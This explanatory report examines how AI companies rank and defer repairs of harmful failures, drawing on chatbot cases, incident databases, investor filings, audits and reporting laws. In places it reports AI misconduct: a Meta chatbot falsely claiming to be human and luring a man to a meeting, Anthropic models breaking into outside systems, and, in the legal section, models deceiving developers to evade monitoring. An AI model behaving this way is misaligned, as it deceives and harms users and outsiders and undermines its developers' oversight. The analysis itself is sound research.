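In June 2025 OpenAI banned the account of a user who had described gun violence to ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal later reported that some employees had wanted to alert the police. OpenAI decided against it because it didn't see a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. In February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI then changed its rules so that it would refer more cases to the police.

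The decision not to contact the police depended on OpenAI's threshold for a referral, and the word "imminent" probably mattered most. OpenAI had recognized at least some of the danger, since it had found the account and banned it, and contacting the police would have taken only minutes. The attack came about eight months after the ban, and a rule that requires imminent danger will exclude a threat that far off, however many people could die.

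The formula used earlier for Meta's advertising bans also applies here. If a needless referral does a thousandth as much harm as a missed attack, staff should report anyone whose chance of attacking is above about 0.1 per cent. At that threshold, 999 of every 1,000 referrals would be of people who would not have attacked anyone. Some would be novelists or people in distress, and a visit from armed officers can itself be dangerous.

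A strict threshold for reporting users also suits the business, because people may avoid a chatbot that could report them. Users' privacy and OpenAI's commercial interest favoured the same decision here, so we can't tell from this case which one OpenAI acted on. The people harmed were third parties, who had no way to know that the account existed.

### Two kinds of mistake at Google

In February 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini drew some historical figures, including German soldiers from the Second World War, as people of the wrong race. Within days, Google stopped Gemini from generating any images of people, and it didn't start restoring the feature until August. Few people suffered much harm, but the pictures were easy to share and made the company look foolish.

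Google hadn't found a way to make the images accurate, so it paused the feature while it looked for one. xAI could have done the same in December 2025 over images that did far more harm. Company culture may explain why the two responded differently, but Google's pause weakens the argument that xAI had to wait for better filters.

In January 2026 The Guardian reported that some of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown above search results, gave wrong health advice, including that people with pancreatic cancer should avoid high-fat food. Specialists recommend the opposite because patients need the calories. Later that month Google removed the summaries for some searches about liver tests, but The Guardian found that slightly rewording the searches could still bring them up. Google disputed some of the criticism and said that most of its summaries were accurate.

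Google could have paused every health summary as quickly as it paused Gemini's pictures, so the technical difficulty was similar. Pausing the pictures deprived people of little, but pausing the summaries would also have removed correct answers that somebody might have needed, and it would have affected Google's main product. A company concerned only with harm might reasonably have chosen the narrower repair, but only if it had checked that the remaining summaries did more good than harm.

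### Meta's rules for romantic chatbots

xAI and OpenAI said their models had behaved in ways the companies didn't want, whereas Meta's written rules allowed a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child. Reuters obtained the rules, a document of more than 200 pages that set out for staff and contractors what Meta's chatbots could acceptably say. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it, according to the Reuters stories on the Pulitzer Prizes website.

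Reuters asked Meta about the document in early August 2025. By the time the story appeared on 14 August, Meta had deleted the passages that allowed romantic roleplay with children, saying they were mistakes that contradicted its policies. The Wall Street Journal had already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers, but the passages stayed in the document until Reuters asked about it.

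Other parts of the document are a useful comparison because deleting a sentence is equally easy whatever its subject. Meta didn't change the rules that let chatbots give false information or engage in romantic roleplay with adults. In one example, a chatbot could say that people with advanced colon cancer are typically treated by poking the stomach with healing crystals. According to the document, no policy required information to be accurate.

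Ranking failures by harm may explain some of these choices. The Facebook users surveyed ranked harm to vulnerable groups such as children first. Many adults want a flirtatious chatbot. Meta also displayed a general warning that answers might be wrong, and its rules prohibited definitive medical advice. But an ill person who believes the answer about crystals could die. The passages Meta deleted were also the ones most likely to cause public outrage, so ranking failures by embarrassment would have led to much the same choices.

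Some adults were vulnerable too. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old from New Jersey who had suffered a stroke, exchanged messages with a Meta chatbot called Big sis Billie. It told him it was real, invited him to visit and gave him an address in New York. On 25 March 2025 he fell while hurrying to catch a train there, and he died three days later. Meta's rules didn't prohibit chatbots from claiming to be real people or proposing to meet.

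Four months after his death, Reuters found that Big sis Billie was still doing both. It is not known when Meta first learned of the death, and the company declined to comment. Meta could quickly have instructed the chatbot not to claim to be human, or withdrawn it, as it had earlier withdrawn a group of celebrity characters. If Meta knew about the death, the difficulty of a fix is therefore a poor explanation for the delay.

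Two people told Reuters that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had criticised product managers for being too cautious about digital companions and had complained that safety restrictions made the companions boring. Meta didn't comment on this. The account is some evidence of motive, but it concerns chatbots in general, so it doesn't show that anyone weighed this particular danger against engagement.

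### Restrictions and disclosures that cost the company

Some companies have given up revenue before a failure hurt anyone. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability, so that they could secure their software first. An attack would probably have harmed third parties. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, but a less clear practical gain in finding them.

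Anthropic lost sales by restricting the model, but the loss may have been fairly small. By June, it had launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use with extra safeguards. A cyberattack traced to its model could have cost the company far more than two months of sales, and news that a model was too dangerous to sell widely may also have attracted customers. Restricting a model before launch is also easier than withdrawing one, because nobody depends on it yet, whereas xAI would have had to remove a feature that millions of people were already using.

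Anthropic has also disclosed embarrassing failures, including cases where its models broke into outside systems. Staying silent would have hurt the company less in the short run, at least if the owners of those systems never found out. But if they had, a concealed break-in would have done the company much more harm than one it had reported itself. OpenAI's six reports carried less commercial risk, because no customer was using the models concerned.

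Concern for this quarter's revenue alone doesn't easily explain these decisions. A company might make them because it takes a longer view of its own interests, as Jensen recommends, or because its staff care about strangers. The dates fit either explanation. A break-in or a large cyberattack gives an outside organisation with lawyers a reason to complain, so harm to outsiders could become expensive for Anthropic. Most of the women in Grok's images had much less power to make the harm expensive for xAI, and many may never have learned that the images existed.

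## Incident databases: which failures draw a response

Ten well-known chatbot failures can't show how often companies leave harmful failures unfixed. Incident databases hold thousands of cases, and researchers have used them to study who gets hurt, who responds and which risks companies disclose. But the main databases depend heavily on news reports, which limits what researchers can learn from them about how companies rank failures.

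### How the databases gather cases

The three main databases are the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) draws on all three, and the last row of the table shows how many entries came from each. Some incidents appear in more than one database.

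| | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a case gets in | Anyone can submit a report; editors review it | Anyone can submit a report; editors review it | Software collects and groups news reports |
| What counts | An alleged harm, or near harm, that involves an AI system | A sudden event that becomes public and causes or could cause harm | An event that led to harm; the monitor also lists hazards |
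| Entries | 1,200 | 1,478 | 7,027 |

The AI Incident Database was inspired by aviation, where specialist investigators publish a detailed account of what went wrong after a crash. Nobody does this for most AI failures, so the database's editors rely on what journalists write, as *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) explains. Journalists usually write about a failure when the harm becomes public. The company may fix it later and has no duty to tell the database, so none of the three databases records when a company fixed a failure.

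Incident databases often don't show when the harm began. *Whose Risks Count?* merged three databases into 9,001 incidents and found a start date for 4,276 of them. For incidents with both dates, the database date was a median of 117 days after the harm began.

Entries also differ widely in how much harm they represent. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two matching entries for 2024, each concerning one person, and 12 for 2025. Those 12 covered somewhere between 10,014 and 110,025 cases of harm, because a few described large groups of users.

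Mengesha and colleagues warn that a raw count of incidents depends on how readily people report harm, how many people use AI, and how often that use hurts someone. A rising count therefore doesn't show that products are getting more dangerous.

### Few companies reply officially

Since 2023 the editors of the AI Incident Database have tagged reports that contain an official response from the company responsible. Richards and colleagues examined the whole database as it stood in March 2025, with 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. They found tagged responses for 48 incidents, in 163 reports. (One passage in the paper gives a total of 64 reports, but only 163 fits its percentages.)

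Only five of the 163 responses were official statements that a developer or operator had volunteered. Most of the others were quotes that journalists or regulators had requested, or reactions from victims, campaigners and legislators. For example, when a hospital algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson pointed out that customers could adjust the model themselves.

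The 48 incidents are only 5 per cent of the database, partly because tagging began late. Among incidents added since then, the share is 5.8 per cent. Neither figure measures how often companies fix failures, because a company can make a statement without fixing anything or fix a failure without announcing it.

In one of the five official statements, Google acknowledged that Gemini was producing inaccurate historical pictures. In another, a security company reported that its robot had collided with a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre. Richards and colleagues found that the statements promised improvement but didn't explain what the companies had learned or would do differently. Yet within days Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people, so a company can act quickly even when its statement is vague.

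Richards and colleagues also offer tentative evidence, from two Microsoft cases, that companies respond more seriously to harming an organisation than to harming users. Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting racist, sexist and antisemitic messages on Twitter within a day of its release, and the company responded with a blog post. In a later entry, Microsoft had harmed an organisation, and it opened an official investigation within a month.

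This would fit the evidence from British finance, where companies lost most when they wronged people who could take their business elsewhere. An organisation is also more likely than an ordinary user to have lawyers and a contact at the company. But two cases can't establish a pattern, and the comparison covers only what Microsoft announced. Microsoft took Tay offline within about a day, which probably did more for the people reading its posts than an investigation would have.

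Among incidents with tagged responses, Richards and colleagues found seven in which a company had built and run the system itself and users were harmed. In three of them, legal or political pressure had forced the company to act. Richards and colleagues describe the responses in the other four as mostly insubstantial, but these included temporarily switching off a feature, which counts as a remedy in triage though it may be inadequate as a public apology.

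In 9.4 per cent of all incidents, nobody knew who had developed or deployed the system. Four-fifths of these involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or recordings. In one case, a fraudster used a cloned voice to impersonate a Canadian couple's son, then posed as his lawyer and asked them for legal fees.

These anonymous cases made up 29 per cent of the incidents with tagged responses, about three times their share of the database, but the responses came from people other than the developers. After reports that fake nude images of pupils had circulated at a New Jersey high school, parents organised meetings, police investigated and legislators promised new laws. A database can't show that a developer deferred a repair if nobody knows who the developer is. This gap mostly affects the record of harm to third parties.

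### What the reported responses consist of

Popchanovska and colleagues counted responses from anyone, including courts and regulators. They took one news article for each of 9,705 entries and had a language model list the responses described in each article. The model found at least one response in 6,902 articles. They classified 6,893 of these and lost the other nine to a formatting error. The table shows the range across the three databases for some of the main types of response. An entry can have more than one type.

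| Type of response | Share of classified entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Legal, regulatory or enforcement action | 33.5–44.6% | Lawsuits, prosecutions, regulators' orders |
| Investigation of the incident | 30.1–42.8% | Internal reviews, searches for the cause |
| Corrective or restrictive action | 19.5–25.2% | A disabled feature, a suspended service |
| Financial or market action | 12.6–15.8% | Compensation, removal from an app store |
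| Avoidance and denial | 3.3–4.4% | Public refusal to accept responsibility |

Corrective action accounts for roughly 14 to 18 per cent of all 9,705 entries. That share may understate how often companies fix failures, and it doesn't show that courts have to step in. Lawsuits leave public records and are more likely to make the news than a fix such as a new output filter. Popchanovska and colleagues expect news reports to miss most internal repairs. They also put technical measures, such as retraining, in a different category from "corrective action".

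The low figure for avoidance and denial is equally hard to interpret. A company that openly refuses to act may make the news, but one that ignores a complaint usually won't. Because companies often defer action without announcing it, these records are likely to miss the behaviour that matters most here.

Popchanovska and colleagues also recorded promised responses along with completed ones, and didn't check whether a promise was kept or a repair worked. Air Canada, for instance, said it would update a chatbot that had given a customer wrong information about fares. The record includes that promise and a tribunal's order to pay the customer about C$812, but not whether the chatbot improved.

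Sometimes the response recorded for one failure belongs to another. One entry covers ChatGPT's false statement that a Norwegian man had killed two of his sons. It was labeled as having led to corrective action because the source article mentioned that Apple had suspended its news summary tool in Britain.

The language model extracted what articles reported fairly accurately. In a sample of 375 extracted statements, a second model classified 87 per cent as faithful to the source. Better software could reduce the remaining errors, but it couldn't find repairs that journalists hadn't described.

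### Who gets hurt, and what developers warn about

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) manually reviewed 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC for *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*. Most incidents harmed people who had not used the system. Malicious use, such as fraud or fake pornography, contributed to 198 incidents, and false statements by a model contributed to 56.

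Li and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to protect these people, who usually have to rely on slow, indirect remedies such as lawsuits. This is another example of low pass-through. The researchers' count suggests that the harms with the weakest commercial consequences may be common, at least among generative AI failures that reach the news.

It is less clear how often AI incidents harm people other than the user. Velázquez and colleagues had earlier analysed 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds and found that the vast majority harmed the user. Li and colleagues attribute the difference in findings to generative AI, which makes it easy to deceive or impersonate strangers. Differences in definitions probably contribute too. Richards and colleagues, who also studied AI of all kinds, found harm to users in 35 per cent of incidents and harm to the general public in 39 per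 cent; some incidents harmed both.

When a report didn't establish whether anyone had been hurt, Li and colleagues assumed the worst plausible outcome. They caution that databases may over-represent sensational cases such as deepfakes. No study therefore gives a reliable figure for the share of AI harm that falls on third parties.

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examines whether developers anticipate these harms. It compares the harms in 869 incidents with the risks listed in *model cards*, the documents in which developers describe a model and its limits. The cards came from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

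| Type of risk | Share of risks in model cards | Share of recorded harms |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| Poor performance and other system failures | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |

Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone accounted for 15 per cent of recorded harms. The gap fits the interviews at IBM, where developers thought first about whether the product would work. But developers mentioned bias more than anything else, and bias can hurt people who aren't customers, so the gap doesn't show that developers ignore everyone but their customers.

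Model cards are also weak evidence of priorities. Of the 64,116 cards with a section on risks, 52,983 kept the default template. Most models on the site are language models, while many of the recorded scams used fake images, video or voices, so their developers could reasonably leave voice cloning off the cards. A developer who warns users about a risk may also have no plan to reduce it.

### What companies tell their investors

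Securities filings are a better guide to what a company considers important, because it can face legal liability for misleading statements in them. US rules require companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to disclose *material* risks. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or keep the shares. This test is called *financial materiality*.

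Under the financial test, a company needs to disclose harm to a stranger only if the harm threatens its finances enough to matter to investors. Its list of risks should therefore reflect how much each one could hurt the business. Some people argue that companies should also disclose serious effects on others, even when these never cost the company anything, a standard known as *impact materiality*.

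In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues tested how well these lists cover real incidents. They used language models to sort both the incidents and the AI risks in 18,229 filings by 328 companies into the same 24 types. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings by a company involved from both before and after the event, and they checked whether those filings mentioned the incident's type of risk.

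| Did the company disclose the type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never | 950 | 50.0% |

Under this lenient test, Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as disclosing the risk of false answers from its Bing chatbot. Even so, half of the incidents involved a type of risk that the company involved had not disclosed before or after the incident.

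The filings covered 67 per cent of system failures, which include errors, false answers and security flaws. They covered only 2 per cent of harms to society, such as disinformation, damage to the supply of reliable information, and concentrated power. In November 2024, for example, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had not disclosed that type of risk and didn't add it afterwards. It had already disclosed the type of risk involved in another incident that month, when its chatbot Gemini told a student to die.

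The same gap appears within individual companies, so it doesn't arise merely because some companies disclose more than others. These are the shares of incidents whose risk type each company had disclosed beforehand:

| Company | System failures | Harms to society |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 66% | 0% |
| Meta | 61% | 4% |
| Microsoft | 60% | 0% |

The size of the gap depends partly on how finely the researchers divided the risks. When they merged the 24 types into seven, the share of harms to society that companies never disclosed fell from 98 to 58 per cent. That was still well above the 33 per cent for system failures, so the finding that companies disclose a smaller share of harms to society than of system failures is more reliable than the 2 per cent figure.

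Fraud is a better test of triage than harms to society, which include problems engineers can't patch, such as concentrated power. Companies never disclosed the risk type for 42 per cent of incidents involving fraud, scams and manipulation. In most of these, someone had misused a company's system, for instance to run deepfake scam adverts on Facebook, and the victims bore the loss. Companies disclosed the risk type in a later filing for 25 per cent of the fraud incidents they hadn't covered beforehand, compared with 9 per cent for all incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues think companies start disclosing fraud risks once they come under pressure.

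The sample leaves out most malicious use. Such use made up 43 per cent of the 9,001 incidents but only 8 per cent of those with matching filings, partly because many reports didn't identify a provider or operator. The sample also excludes private companies, including OpenAI, which had links to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

Disclosure has improved quickly. The share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in filings fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026. But companies don't seem to have been reacting to their own failures. They began to disclose many AI risks at about the same time, after ChatGPT's release. Of the 972 occasions when a company disclosed a new type of risk, only 6 per cent came within a year of an incident of that type at the same company. For harms to society, the share never disclosed fell only from 99 per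 cent before 2024 to 96 per cent since.

These filings do not show what companies repaired, because a company can warn investors about a failure and not fix it, or fix it without mentioning it in a filing. When companies disclosed the risk both before and after an incident, they left the relevant passage unchanged in 45 per cent of cases. About 1 per cent of all 1,901 incidents led to a revision that named the technology, product or harm involved.

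Allmendinger and colleagues describe some real changes but attribute them to pressure from regulators, courts or the press. Meta shut down face recognition on Facebook in November 2021, eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement.

A filing can also omit a failure that staff take seriously. Alphabet is so large that a harmful answer from Gemini may not matter to an investor, whereas a similar failure could threaten a small company. The omissions therefore show that the company didn't consider a harm a significant risk to the whole business, though a product team might still have made it its top priority.

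### News coverage selects the cases and prompts the responses

The studies of incidents all share a reporting bias, because journalists prefer surprising and controversial events and the databases draw mainly on English-language reports. Gradual harm may never produce an event to report. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, gives emotional dependence and subtle persuasion as examples. It also notes that every case was reported by an adult, such as a journalist or a regulator, and none included a child's own account.

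Coverage also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which examines insurance for AI agents, notes that public interest in AI brings in more reports, while individual failures become less newsworthy as AI becomes routine. Its best guess is that underreporting is now the larger effect.

A worse problem for studying deferral is that news coverage both puts a case in the database and gives the company a reason to act. For example, Meta deleted its rules on romantic chats with children after Reuters asked about them. If journalists overlook harm to third parties, the database can hide the difference researchers are looking for.

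In the invented example below, 1,000 failures hurt users and 1,000 equally harmful failures hurt third parties. Journalists cover 20 per cent of the first group but only 2 per cent of the second, whose victims often don't know that AI was involved. Companies fix 80 per cent of the failures that reach the news and 10 per cent of the rest.

| | Failures that hurt users | Failures that hurt third parties |
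|---|---|---|
| In the news | 200 | 20 |
| In the news and fixed | 160 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
| Not in the news | 800 | 980 |
| Not in the news but fixed | 80 (10%) | 98 (10%) |
| **All failures fixed** | **240 (24%)** | **114 (11%)** |

Companies fix failures that hurt users about twice as often as the other kind, but a researcher who had only the database would see them fixing 80 per cent of both and conclude that they treat everyone alike. A bias towards slow repairs can also make companies look worse than they are, as with the well-known chatbot cases.

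Researchers can't remove this bias by counting the articles about each incident. Richards and colleagues spoke to one of the AI Incident Database's most frequent submitters, who stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing interesting or time ran out. The number of reports on an incident therefore depends partly on how long a volunteer kept searching.

### What a database would need to measure deferral

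To test deferral directly, researchers would need to know how long each failure stayed unfixed after the company learned of it and whether there was a good reason for the wait.

| Field | What it would allow | Present position |
|---|---|---|
| Date the company first knew | Measure the delay from the right day | Missing |
| Date and type of each remedy | Distinguish a quick filter from later retraining | Missing, though news reports mention some remedies |
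| Result of a later test | Distinguish a fix from a promise | Missing |
| Who was hurt | Compare users, customers and third parties | Partly recorded |
| How many people, and how badly | Compare failures of similar harm severity | Partly recorded |
| Expected cost to the company | Test whether cost predicts speed | Missing |
| Available remedies and the time each would take | Allow for difficult repairs | Missing |
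| How the case came to light, and when the press covered it | Estimate the effect of news coverage | Partly recorded |

Each failure would also need its own identifier, separate from the incidents it causes. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open question whether repeated harm from the same failure counts as one incident or many. For triage, one failure that hurts 50 people should be a single case with 50 victims and one delay.

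With these fields, researchers could use *survival analysis*, a method from medicine for studying how long it takes until something happens. A simple version would be

daily chance of repair = *b* × e^(*aT* + *cH* + *dD* + *fN*)

where *b* is a baseline rate, *T* is 1 if the failure hurt third parties and 0 if it hurt customers, *H* is harm severity, *D* is the difficulty of the repair, and *N* is news coverage. The data would determine the other letters. If *a* came out at −0.7, a failure that hurt third parties would have about half the daily chance of repair of an otherwise similar failure that hurt customers, because e^−0.7 is about 0.5.

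The method can include failures that nobody has fixed yet. This is essential because leaving them out can make a company look faster than it is. Suppose a company fixed five failures in ten days each and left five others open for 200 days. Counting only the completed repairs would give an average delay of ten days.

With equal numbers of failures in the two groups, about 65 dated repairs would give researchers an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that large. They would need more to account for difficulty and news coverage. The databases already contain thousands of incidents, but they lack repair dates.

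Until those exist, repeat incidents offer a rough substitute. If a product keeps failing in the same way, the company evidently hasn't fully fixed it, whatever it has announced. Richards and colleagues found 41 incidents involving Tesla crashes in the AI Incident Database. According to one news report, a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, had hit a parked emergency vehicle for the third time. But the number of crashes can rise because there are more Teslas on the road. Researchers would have to compare crashes with distance driven, much as Mengesha and colleagues recommend separating harm from exposure. For most AI products, the usage figures they would need aren't public.

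Regulators could require companies to supply the missing dates. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report some serious incidents to the authorities, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that it doesn't require those authorities to combine or publish the reports. California's law, and New York's from 2027, apply only to a handful of developers and only to catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model, so neither would cover an ordinary voice-clone fraud.

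## When outsiders publish a failure or set a deadline

If business cost drives the ranking, a failure should rise in it when outsiders make the failure more expensive by publishing it, naming the company, setting a deadline or imposing a fine. A few studies have compared companies that came under this kind of pressure with companies that didn't, which is the nearest thing to an experiment on how companies rank failures.

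### An audit that named companies

The best-known comparison for AI began in May 2017, when researchers tested three products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guess a person's gender from a photograph. All three made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with men. The researchers sent the companies the results in December 2017 and named them publicly in February 2018.

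*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added products from Amazon and Kairos. For each product, the table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest group error rates.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
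| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Unknown | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Unknown | 31.4 |

IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the results, and the other two named companies took just over six months. All three companies' error rates for darker-skinned women fell, by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's product still misjudged 31.4 per cent of darker-skinned women but made no mistakes with lighter-skinned men.

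This is suggestive, but it isn't a controlled experiment. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved just as much from a worse start. Kairos had also responded publicly to the first audit, so it was under some pressure too. With only five companies, we can't rule out that the three named companies were about to release better versions anyway.

The repair was also good for the companies' business. Their overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, which made the products better for paying customers. A company might respond less readily if the repair helped only people who weren't its customers.

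*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) supplies part of the missing evidence. It used photographs of 80 celebrities to test three companies' products in October 2019. By then the second audit had named Amazon, and its gap on gender had fallen to 0.5 points. Microsoft's was 0.25 points. Clarifai, which no earlier audit had covered, had a gap of 19.1 points. Celebrities may be easier to classify than the people in the earlier photographs, so Amazon's 0.5 points isn't strictly comparable with its earlier figure. But Clarifai's product did much worse than the other two on the same photographs.

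### Software patches and mine safety

Security researchers have long argued about whether publishing a software flaw gets it fixed sooner. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) used survival analysis to compare how quickly companies patched public flaws and flaws that only the company knew about. Publication made a patch nearly two and a half times as likely on any given day. If a company had a 1 per cent chance of patching a secret flaw each day, publication would cut the average wait from 100 days to about 40.

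Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a blog post that reanalyses data from the study, found in a simple comparison that publicly disclosed flaws stayed unpatched for longer than privately reported ones. This is probably because people tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and companies fix those first.

The post also estimates that publication speeds up repairs of mild flaws much more than repairs of severe ones, but this estimate is little help because the blogger seems to have misread the model. A positive number for private reporting means a higher daily chance of a patch, not a longer wait. Arora and colleagues found that companies patched severe flaws faster.

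Publishing a software flaw tells attackers how to use it, so the company's customers are in more danger until it releases a patch. Publishing a jailbreak has a similar effect. Publicly reporting that a chatbot encourages self-harm mostly damages the company's reputation, so it may not speed up a fix as much.

Mining is a better test case for harm to people who aren't customers. In April 2010 an explosion killed 29 miners in West Virginia. Congress then required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their safety records in their financial reports. The records had been on a government website since 2000, so the law revealed nothing new, but it changed who was likely to see them.

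Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners didn't have to file. Their working paper, *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (2016), covers 151 companies. Citations for safety violations at the filing companies' mines fell by 11 per cent relative to the other mines, and injuries fell by 13 per cent, but labour costs at the coal mines rose by about 0.9 per cent of revenue.

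This design is much stronger than the face audit because the two groups of mines had followed similar trends for a decade before the law. They had also responded similarly to a 2006 safety law that applied to all mines, which makes it less likely that the 2010 disaster alone explains the difference. Citations that companies didn't have to disclose did not increase, so inspectors don't seem to have protected companies by downgrading serious violations.

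The pressure may have come from investors. When a company reported that inspectors had issued an imminent-danger order, its shares fell by an average of 0.41 per cent. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, mutual funds reduced their ownership more than twice as much after such a report as when the order appeared only on the government website. Funds that promised to invest responsibly reacted most.

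AI companies' filings give investors much less to react to. *Whose Risks Count?* cites figures showing that 12 per cent of S&P 500 companies named AI as a material risk in 2023 and 72 per cent did in 2025. General warnings that AI may go wrong don't let anyone compare companies the way counts of serious violations do, and AI has no equivalent of the inspectors who produce those counts.

### How a flaw report travels

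Outsiders can't pressure a company if their reports never reach the right people. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI needs standard flaw reports, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and a shared way to pass reports on. A follow-up paper, *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), describes a working system.

An initial review of 12 existing reporting systems found that only three let people report anonymously. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Researchers who found a flaw in several companies' models often had to fill in a separate form for each company. There was little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

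FLARE-AI accepts any kind of flaw, including the content issues that most bug bounties exclude. The person reporting it first answers whether it has already hurt anyone, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the system shows where to report it and then stops, because possessing the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise, the person fills in six required items and up to 30 in total, depending on the earlier answers.

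The system then produces a report that other software can read. The reporter can download it or choose who receives it from a list of developers, security agencies and incident databases. If the report names a model, the system suggests that model's developer and other relevant recipients. One submission about a self-harm failure could reach several chatbot companies and the AI Incident Database.

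Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 people from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Security researchers tested early versions of the reporting system by submitting real flaws they had already found, and their complaints led to clearer wording and an "unknown" option. Several organisations have agreed to connect to the system. Nobody has yet measured whether it increases the number of reports or speeds up repairs. Developers have no deadline for acting on the reports they receive.

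In the consultation, organisations that receive reports said they need to know whether the reporter has gone public or is about to, because this is critical for deciding what to handle first. Only two of the 12 systems had a question about this. A company could have a good reason to want this information, since a published jailbreak is more dangerous than a secret one, but a company that cared only about bad press would want it too.

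Sidhu and colleagues propose a common reporting template and guidelines for monitoring AI systems after release. They cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. They also examine a draft European Commission form for recording when an incident began, when it ended and when someone detected it. Incident databases lack these dates, among others. But the form doesn't specify whether an incident ends when the company fixes the system or when the harm stops, and its questions about who was affected focus on users, so the record could easily leave out third parties.

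### Which failures the laws make companies report

Reporting laws can make it expensive for a company to stay silent. Whether they affect the ranking depends first on which failures they cover.

The European Union's AI Act defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of "high-risk" systems, a legal category that covers uses such as hiring, must report a disruption of infrastructure within two days, a death within 10 days and any other serious incident within 15 days. The most powerful general-purpose models have separate reporting rules.

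**California.** The text of the law known as SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a *critical safety incident* after discovering it. There are four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers set in training) without permission, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
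- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property losses. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

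New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition, as Sidhu and colleagues note, but gives companies 72 hours to report. The duty also applies when a company reasonably believes that an incident has happened, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

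The table applies these definitions to three failures. The answers are based on a plain reading of the text, which a court or regulator could interpret differently.

| Failure | EU: serious incident? | California and New York: critical safety incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot encourages a user's suicide | Yes, if it contributed to the death; 10 days if the duty covers the product | No. There is one death, and no stolen model, loss of control or deception |
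| Fraudsters use cloned voices to take $3,000 from each of 10,000 people | Unclear. The losses would have to count as serious harm to property | No. The total is $30 million, and people ran the fraud |
| A model enters an outside company's system and does no damage | Probably not, unless it breached rights such as privacy | No, unless it also deceived its developer as described above |

A larger fraud wouldn't necessarily change the result, because it would still consist of many separate thefts directed by people. An AI agent that stole over $1 billion in one incident without meaningful human oversight would qualify. The makers of a voice-cloning tool may also fall outside the American laws, which apply only to models trained with enormous amounts of computing power.

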